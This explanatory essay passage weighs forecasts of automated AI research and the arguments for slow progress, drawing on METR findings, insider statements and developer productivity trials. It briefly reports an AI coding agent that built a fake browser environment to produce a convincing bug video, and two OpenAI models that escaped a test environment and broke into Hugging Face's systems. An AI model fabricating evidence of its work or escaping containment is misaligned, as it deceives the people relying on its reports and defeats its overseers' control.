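The forecasts changed again less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. In the group's model, automated coding comes before automated research, so the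 update implies that AI will probably automate coding by the end of 2027.

The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's index of AI ability was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since the extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, AI alone would make progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario, although in August they had judged that real progress was behind it. The August comparison combined several indicators, while the November one covered only how much AI was speeding up research.

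The factor of 1.9 is uncertain. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests produced values from 1.1 to 2.9. With a factor of 1.1 and the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report because it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning that moved the forecast.

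Some people who expect rapid progress also thought the group's forecasts were too aggressive. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that people were starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Zvi also reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration METR described. Such a surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but also suggests that the earlier distribution was too narrow.

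Naam raises a more basic objection by comparing test results with real work, and the group had partly anticipated it. In April 2025, Lifland thought a horizon of six months on real work might be enough for a superhuman coder, but required ten years on METR's tidier tasks, 20 times as long, to allow for the difference. Naam found gaps of more than 20-fold at OpenAI and Google.

Again, how much such a gap delays automated coding depends on the shape of the trend. OpenAI's gap adds 20 months if every doubling takes 4 months, but only about 5 or 6 months in the simplified calculation with a required horizon of one year if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The uplift method avoids this problem in principle, because it concerns the speed of real engineers. But the November forecast relies heavily on Anthropic's index, and most of the tests in that index have clear goals and easily checked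 results.

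## AI company insiders and outside researchers on automated AI research

The AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward to 2027 largely because of what METR had seen inside Anthropic. AI company employees see such evidence every day, and many of them expect AI to take over much of AI research within a few years. Academic researchers tend to be more doubtful, although opinions vary in both groups.

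### Leaders' forecasts and targets

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In a written recap, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025), he presented the dates as goals and warned, "We may totally fail at this goal." He gave no probability for either date.

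In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built its research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The AI researcher it plans for 2028 would also work under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach this second target while people still chose the research goals. However, Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a fully automated research system, made up of many AI agents, by 2028.

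Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes his view from January 2026 that Anthropic "may be only 1–2 years away" from AI that builds the next generation of AI by itself. In May, according to Lermen, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is the most informative of these because it includes a probability.

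### The staff letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that progress might be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

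The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 on August 2. Amodei, Clark and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. The letter followed a security breach in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Some people may have signed because of the breach, regardless of when they expected AI research to be automated.

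"Could be close" is a weak claim, and someone who saw a 10% chance of automated research by 2028 could have endorsed it. The signers' comments vary. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know "whether or when" a slowdown would be necessary, while Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. In an intelligence explosion, AI designs better AI, which then does the same even faster. Zvi concluded that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified, which is true of some signers, but the letter's wording is more cautious.

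Zvi also reports that, in an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages use staff counts from LinkedIn, which presumably include people in sales, law and other jobs, so the shares among researchers were probably higher. Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, because an employee might have agreed about the technology but objected to involving the government.

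### What insiders can see

Company researchers use new models weeks or months before the public does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's index of AI ability was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, based partly on scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's previous estimate, which excluded the newest of these models, was 1.7. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. As of August, Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration. An outsider with only the public scores could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

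The difference in access also affects people who follow the subject closely. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal of evidence from METR's report but conceded that it makes the findings harder for others to check.

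Insiders also see how their colleagues' work is changing. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at public prices in August, and OpenAI later reported a figure of $2,400 for October. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute, which is one of the things AI researchers most want.

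These figures show that researchers value the agents, but they don't measure how much faster AI is improving. High-level planning was only a minimal part of the agents' output. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Insiders can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because the employees answered quick Slack polls and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In a separate survey of AI use at work that METR published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.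 People presumably did some of the extra work only because AI made it easier.

### Commercial interests and selection

Forecasts of rapid progress can help a company attract customers and investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out. On December 1, 2026, Altman said that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and would probably do so again in 2027. He was speaking at an Amazon conference where OpenAI and Amazon announced joint products, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

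AI companies also have some incentives not to exaggerate. Warning the public that a product may soon be impossible to control invites regulation, and Anthropic withheld evidence that would have made its claims of rapid progress more convincing. Altman also said after the Hugging Face breach, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

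Selection may matter more for ordinary employees. Researchers who expect AI to transform the world have an extra reason to join a company building it, while those who expect a plateau may prefer a university. Company researchers would then be more optimistic on average even if nothing they saw at work had changed their minds.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking about these influences as well as the researchers' expectations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits.

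Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through publications on self-improving AI, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations from other participants. The sample therefore favors people already interested in the subject. One author sorted the answers into themes, and an AI model classified each person's position for the charts. Nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

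Seventeen participants described much the same path. AI first speeds up researchers' work, especially programming, while people check the results. It then handles parts of a research project by itself while people set the direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. A company researcher thought these steps were close together, since a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at [machine learning] R&D".

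Others saw a larger gap before the last stage. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can easily produce many of both. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even people with decades of experience struggle to tell which are valuable. AI models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, which could make this skill especially hard to teach them.

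Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Sixteen participants doubted, for technical reasons, that growth would be explosive, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself. Most of the skeptics therefore accepted that AI could help build better AI, but questioned how far or how fast the process would go.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher criticized the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual change. One PhD student doubted that current models could have groundbreaking ideas but still expected AI to find much more efficient ways of pretraining within one or two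 years.

Participants suggested several reasons for the divide. At the companies, leaders encourage discussion of self-improving AI, and one researcher recalled that earlier arguments about why progress would stop had "just turned out to be false". In universities, raising the subject can harm a career. One student said people risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described skepticism as part of academic culture. Participants at the companies said "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, while more skeptical participants thought the companies exaggerated to please investors. Both groups seem to reward the opinion already common among them, which is a reason to discount academic doubts as well as company optimism.

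Karger and colleagues found almost no difference between economists and a group that combined AI company employees with people from policy institutions. That grouping may have hidden the difference that Field and colleagues found, or the difference may disappear in a larger sample. Field and colleagues also conducted their interviews before coding agents improved so much in late 2025 and 2026, so the academics may have changed their minds since.

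Outsiders may see less of the evidence in the future. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant argued that $100,000 of compute might produce research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, so selling access to the models would waste the compute. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that AI companies have to raise billions of dollars and need to show investors growing revenue.

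### The CSET workshop

Company researchers and outsiders discussed the same questions in person in July 2025, at a closed day-and-a-half workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress toward very advanced AI or slower progress and an early plateau. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed, four of which the paper describes.

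| Model | How much of AI research AI automates | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | More and more, and finally all of it | Research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive |
| Fizzle | More and more | Each gain does too little to produce the next, and AI's abilities level off early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks, such as coding and running experiments | The remaining human tasks keep the pace manageable |
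| Expanding pie | Some tasks, while people keep finding new ones that AI can't do | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

AI research could be automated even as progress stagnates. In the fizzle model, AI does nearly all the work at an AI company, but each improvement becomes so hard to find that AI's abilities hardly change. In the opposite case, the expanding pie, progress is rapid but companies still need their researchers.

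Participants who expected rapid progress thought that better AI would soon overcome any remaining obstacles. The others thought AI might keep struggling with "messy" tasks, which have vague goals or depend on other people, and that a shortage of compute could limit the number of experiments. Participants also disagreed about what automated AI research would mean for other fields. Some thought an AI that could do such research would succeed at almost anything. Others expected it to need new data and time for trial and error in each field, because in many sciences even the best experts have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

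Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance, since each side can explain away the other's evidence. When AI had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, skeptics could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, and optimists as a software problem that would soon disappear. If AI automates more tasks, optimists can expect it to automate the rest even faster, while skeptics can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. Skeptics can say the same about METR's report on Anthropic, because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

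Participants still thought better data was worth collecting, such as how much compute companies spend on experiments designed by AI, or whether they stop hiring junior engineers. But the most important evidence may come late. Toner and colleagues rank the work from easiest to hardest as engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting a research strategy. AI might show little ability to set strategy until shortly before it can do everything.

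One of the coauthors is Kathleen Fisher, whom the essay on funding formal methods listed among the senior figures likely to be skeptical of AI. Workshop participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. Fisher could agree and still consider an explosion unlikely.

### Whether full automation is close

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress examined the claim behind the staff letter. It interpreted the letter as saying that companies are close to "fully" automating AI R&D, by which the institute means that AI runs the entire process. This is a stronger claim than the employees made.

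The institute looked at two abilities, software engineering and the research taste to choose good experiments. For engineering, it relied on METR's time horizons and on an Anthropic test in which AI models did significantly better than people at speeding up another model's training in the same amount of time. The evidence on research taste is thinner. In one project, Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group, and success on a problem with a numerical score may not carry over to deciding which problems are worth studying.

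The Institute for Progress also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will have automated more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032, four years after OpenAI's target. In a shorter version of the assessment, Fist and Khan add that a shortage of compute or the growing difficulty of finding improvements could keep AI progress at its current rate even as automation increases.

The institute concluded that rapid progress toward full automation has empirical support, but that its arrival can't be dated from the data. This is a fair reading, and it supports the direction of the insiders' forecasts better than their dates. METR's later visit to Anthropic strengthened the evidence that AI speeds up research. Employees told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant in October 2026, but METR saw signs that AI would soon do more by itself. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over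 the next 12 months, but Infobae reported that METR was not confident of this and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

### Why automating most tasks may not be enough

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 8 days, but people still spend 20 days choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The project takes 28 days in total, so it is only about 3.6 times as fast as before.

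If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists originally used to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
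| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The formula offers one way to reconcile two very different numbers from Anthropic. If AI made 52% of the work 12 times as fast, as employees estimated for their own jobs, and didn't speed up the rest, research as a whole would be 1.9 times as fast. The match could be a coincidence, because the polls are unreliable and AI probably caused only part of the acceleration. But employees can be right that AI makes them far more productive at their own tasks even if the company's progress speeds up much less.

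Waiting for experiments can limit how much AI speeds up research, even if it replaces every researcher. If 25 days of a 100-day project go to running experiments on scarce chips, an AI that did all the human work instantly would make the project four times as fast. To go faster, the company would need more chips, or experiments from which it learns more for the same amount of compute. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

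Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but real research is more flexible. An AI with mediocre judgment might compensate by testing a hundred ideas where a person would test five, if it has the resources to run the experiments. A group's share of the tasks can also differ from its share of the time. If the last 1% of tasks take up 10% of researchers' time, automating the other 99% makes research at most 10 times as fast, not 100.

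Most of the possible speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks. If AI did its share of the work instantly, automating 50% of the work would make it 2 times as fast, 80% would make it 5 times as fast, 90% 10 times and 99% 100 times. An AI company could therefore see moderate acceleration for years and then a sudden jump, or never reach the jump because AI never masters the last few tasks. METR found a speed-up of about two at Anthropic, which is consistent with either outcome.

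## The case for slow progress or stagnation

Many skeptics expect people to still do much of the software engineering after 2030, but for different reasons. Suppose Ines, Tomas and Priya all predict that an online shop will employ as many engineers in 2030 as it does now. Ines thinks AI will hardly improve from here. Tomas thinks it will keep getting better at writing code but still won't be able to decide what should happen to a customer's voucher. Priya thinks AI will be able to do the whole job by then, but that the shop will need another ten years to reorganize around it.

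Evidence can weaken one of the three views without affecting the other two. A famous theorem proved with AI counts heavily against Ines's view but hardly at all against Priya's. People tend to merge the three views in public debate, so they take a disappointing model as proof that jobs are safe and an impressive one as proof that jobs are about to disappear.

### Predictions of a stall

Predictions like Ines's became common after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins described progress as "slowing down to a crawl" and cited Gary Marcus, who thought AI was no longer getting much better. Later models have proved this wrong. By METR's measure, the best models of November 2026 can complete software tasks roughly 11 times as long as those GPT-5 could complete.

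In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus predicted that many people would agree in 2026 that scaling had reached "a point of diminishing returns". OpenAI's training loss then fell much faster that year than before. New research contributed to this as well as compute, so Marcus could still be right that simply enlarging the old models would have achieved little. But anyone who expected AI companies to run out of improvements in 2026 was wrong.

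Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped build modern AI, argues that scaling language models will never produce human-level AI. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he points out that a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, yet a four-year-old has already taken in more raw data through sight and touch. Xataka also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, which developers could use up between 2026 and 2032. A developer that started with 30 trillion tokens and doubled its training text every year would reach that limit in a little over three years.

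The shortage of text has not stopped progress so far. Models can practice on problems with checkable answers, which gives developers training material that nobody had to write. A shortage could still matter later in the decade, especially for work that has no checkable answers. Electricity could also slow progress, but the OECD's sources expect it to limit growth in compute only around 2030. These limits are better reasons to expect a slowdown near the end of the decade than now.

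LeCun's conclusion, like the AAAI survey's question on scaling, is about one method. François Chollet, who co-founded a prize for progress toward AGI, has a similar view. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet reports that Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI but thought they could still become more powerful, more autonomous and more useful to businesses. His forecast is compatible with very fast progress in programming.

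Marcus attributes the recent gains to ordinary software that AI companies have built around their models. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports a November interview in which he said that the companies had quietly given up relying on larger models alone. He says they have been adding this software since late 2023, as he had recommended in 2022. Programmers call it a harness. It runs the commands that the model requests and controls what information the model receives. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its coding agent Claude Code. It contained more than 500,000 lines of code, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop.

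This argument may show that Marcus is right about how to build AI, but it doesn't support the prediction that progress will stall. If hybrid systems work, they can replace engineers just as well as pure language models could. The 98.4% figure is also little evidence of where the ability comes from, because a model's knowledge is stored in billions of learned numbers that don't count as lines of code. Training loss, which measures the model without any harness, improved too.

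### Mathematics and the question of breadth

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, unproven since 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year.

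Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that the success would carry over to other fields. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the AI for months. The work also relied on Lean to check every step and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which impressed people but changed little outside chess.

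The comparison understates the AI's abilities, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude also writes software. But Marcus is right that the proof depended on a reliable check, and nobody yet knows how broadly such methods apply. According to Understanding AI, models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. When OpenAI published 706 mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system behind them could be a legitimate step toward AGI or could have no generality at all, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell.

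AI has so far kept improving despite weak generalization, but weak generalization is still a good reason to expect uneven improvement. Software lies somewhere between mathematics and wedding planning, because a computer can check only part of the work.

### Whether the money will last

Marcus now puts more weight on economics. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 13, 2026), Marcus argued that AI companies use similar methods and data, so competition pushes prices down and leaves little profit. Training costs keep rising, and one family of Anthropic models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. Over six months, shares of the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 29%, Oracle 35%, and the cloud company CoreWeave 54%. Marcus accepts that reliability may be improving, but doubts it is improving fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment.

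The technical results of 2026 have weakened this argument for a stall less than any other. AI companies need outside money to keep expanding their compute, and the OECD's stall scenario includes investors withdrawing. But share prices are a poor measure of technical progress. Marcus links the fall partly to an election and to a change of leadership at Nvidia, whose chief executive was back by the end of the month. He also admits that he had been warning of poor returns since August 2023 and that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Low AI prices hurt AI companies' profits but make AI cheaper for the shop to use, so an investment slump could slow the development of new models while existing ones spread faster.

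### Engineering beyond writing code

Tomas accepts all the recent progress and still expects engineers to keep their jobs. Software engineering researchers Roychoudhury and Zeller made a version of this case in *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (March 2025). They pointed out that at least half the effort in software engineering goes into understanding and maintaining existing software. An engineer who changes an old program has to know what it does when it runs and what unwritten assumptions it relies on.

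Language models learn mainly from the text of programs, which Roychoudhury and Zeller thought was a poor guide to how programs behave. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible paths, and real software has far more decisions. The causes of a fault may be spread over millions of lines of code. The researchers proposed training additional models on records of programs running, such as which branches a program took and what values its variables had. A model trained this way on a shop's software might then answer a question like "Where could this refund amount have come from?", and an engineer could run the program to check the answer.

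Human engineers face the same explosion of paths, so this difficulty alone doesn't distinguish them from AI. The verified xv6 operating system is strong evidence that AI can now reason about how programs run, although the agents had a proof assistant to correct them. Roychoudhury and Zeller had said that language models would need such help and couldn't take over "by themselves". Their claim is still true, but it matters less now that agents routinely run code and use analysis tools.

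Roychoudhury and Zeller's point about maintenance has held up better, since open-source maintainers have rejected many AI-written changes that passed the tests. They also asked who would understand or repair a machine-written system after a catastrophic failure, and there may be no one who can answer for a program that an agent wrote.

Researchers from MIT, Berkeley and other universities give a more detailed list of obstacles in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025). They classify tasks by how much of a program they affect, how difficult the reasoning is, and how much human involvement they need. They name nine challenges, including long-term planning, understanding a large body of existing code, using uncommon programming languages and collaborating with people. One of their examples is a company that spent a year moving its software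 from one version of the language Scala to the next. Another is COBOL, a decades-old language in which banks and other businesses still run more than 220 billion lines of code. Fewer and fewer programmers know COBOL, but a mistake in translating the code into a modern language could disrupt payments.

Gu and colleagues expected researchers to overcome much of this. They thought AI could take over most routine development while people decided what to build and made the difficult trade-offs. By late 2026 AI had made great progress on several of their nine challenges. It can handle very hard reasoning, write long proofs in Rocq, which few people know, and translate a library like zlib. But zlib is tiny compared with a bank's COBOL code. AI still finds it harder to collaborate and to judge work that has no simple test.

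### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. He thought agents were "cognitively lacking" and would take about a decade to fix (Coacci, 2025). Willison (2025) pointed out that Karpathy was using a demanding definition of an agent: a system that works like an employee or intern.

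Coding agents improved much sooner than Andrej Karpathy had expected. He still wrote 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, but in December agents did 80% of the work, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

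Karpathy clearly underestimated how soon agents would change programming, but he still compared their conceptual mistakes to those of "sloppy junior developers" and found that they acted on wrong assumptions. A human employee learns from such mistakes, but a commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that current models have no architecture for continual learning and that neither more training nor longer prompts can really replace it. In 2026, people at OpenAI still had to help agents with many of their longer tasks. The forecast that agents need until about 2035 to work like employees could therefore still prove right, although Karpathy's early error about coding is a reason to give it less weight.

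Reliability is a related problem. Programmer Dan Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes an agent that submitted a convincing video of a software bug appearing after a particular change. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the agent had built a fake browser environment to produce the video. He went on to use agents heavily, so he evidently found them worth the trouble, but a person had to notice that the video was fake.

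### The decide-execute-deliver sandwich

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make the most developed argument that engineers will remain, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the program, and delivering a result that the team has tested and takes responsibility for. AI has compressed the middle layer, but they think better AI alone won't remove the other two.

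Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. If AI makes coding eight times as fast and nothing else changes, Amdahl's law implies that developers' work overall becomes 1.09 times as fast when coding takes 9% of their time, and 2.1 times as fast when it takes 61%. Coding would have to take about 26% of their time to produce the 30% increase in releases.

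However, releases are an imperfect measure of output. Eight times the code in 1.3 times as many releases means about six times as many lines per release. Some of the extra code may be padding, but some may be features that users wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that, in a set of recorded sessions with coding agents, developers kept only 44% of the agent-written code in the version they saved. These developers had chosen to share their sessions, so the percentage may not be typical.

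Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a decision, that decision stops being a competitive advantage, and people move on to harder ones. The theory is hard to refute, because they can always place the remaining human work one level higher. The theory also assumes that there will always be a higher level at which people add enough value to be worth their pay. The AI Futures Project's automated coder would test this directly, because a company that had one would need the AI more than it needed the people in the sandwich's outer layers. As of December 2026, no company appears to have one, and the sandwich remains a plausible explanation of why engineers still have jobs.

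### Trials of developers with and without AI

METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 to test how AI affects real programming. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) stresses that they still believed AI was speeding them up. Their mistake is a reason to be cautious about all self-reported gains, including the large ones that Anthropic's employees reported in 2026.

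METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

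Both confidence intervals from METR's second trial include zero, so the tools could have had no effect. Bowley warns against treating the result as proof of an 18% boost, and METR considers the data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement. Developers had come to depend on the tools so much that many didn't want to do half of their work without them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

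Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Holding back such tasks can make the measured time saving too small. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the rest. If the developer submits all ten, AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, AI cuts the total for the other seven from 14 hours to 13, a measured saving of 7%.

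*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in METR's data. The estimated speed-up was 6% over all tasks, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The tasks missing from the trial could have shown larger gains, but nobody can tell from the remaining tasks how much larger.

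Newer agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The trial that found a slowdown is therefore good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but not about today's. Few people who still cite the trial mention METR's more recent assessment.

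Researchers have since studied finished work. Epoch AI examined the public code for OpenAI's Codex agent and used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change unaided. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes were estimated at more than 24 hours of work. The estimates depend on AI judging the size of the changes, and Codex's own developers are probably among its most skilled users.

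Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that, under several standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and concise as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The GitHub study found the same eightfold increase in code but a far smaller increase in releases, so lines of code alone aren't enough to measure how much useful work AI adds.

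### AI as normal technology

Priya's view doesn't depend on AI having any particular weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed the world over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, people's decisions to adopt those products, and the diffusion of the products through society. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

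Safety concerns slow the process further. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helps predict sepsis only after the doctor has recognized it.

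AI also learns from experience more slowly in the real world than in games. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each new stage of testing had to be safe. Much of the knowledge in a company isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately at each one. People may also make little use of the tools they have. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

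Narayanan and Kapoor predict that large economic effects will take decades and that more and more jobs will consist of specifying and supervising the work of AI. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

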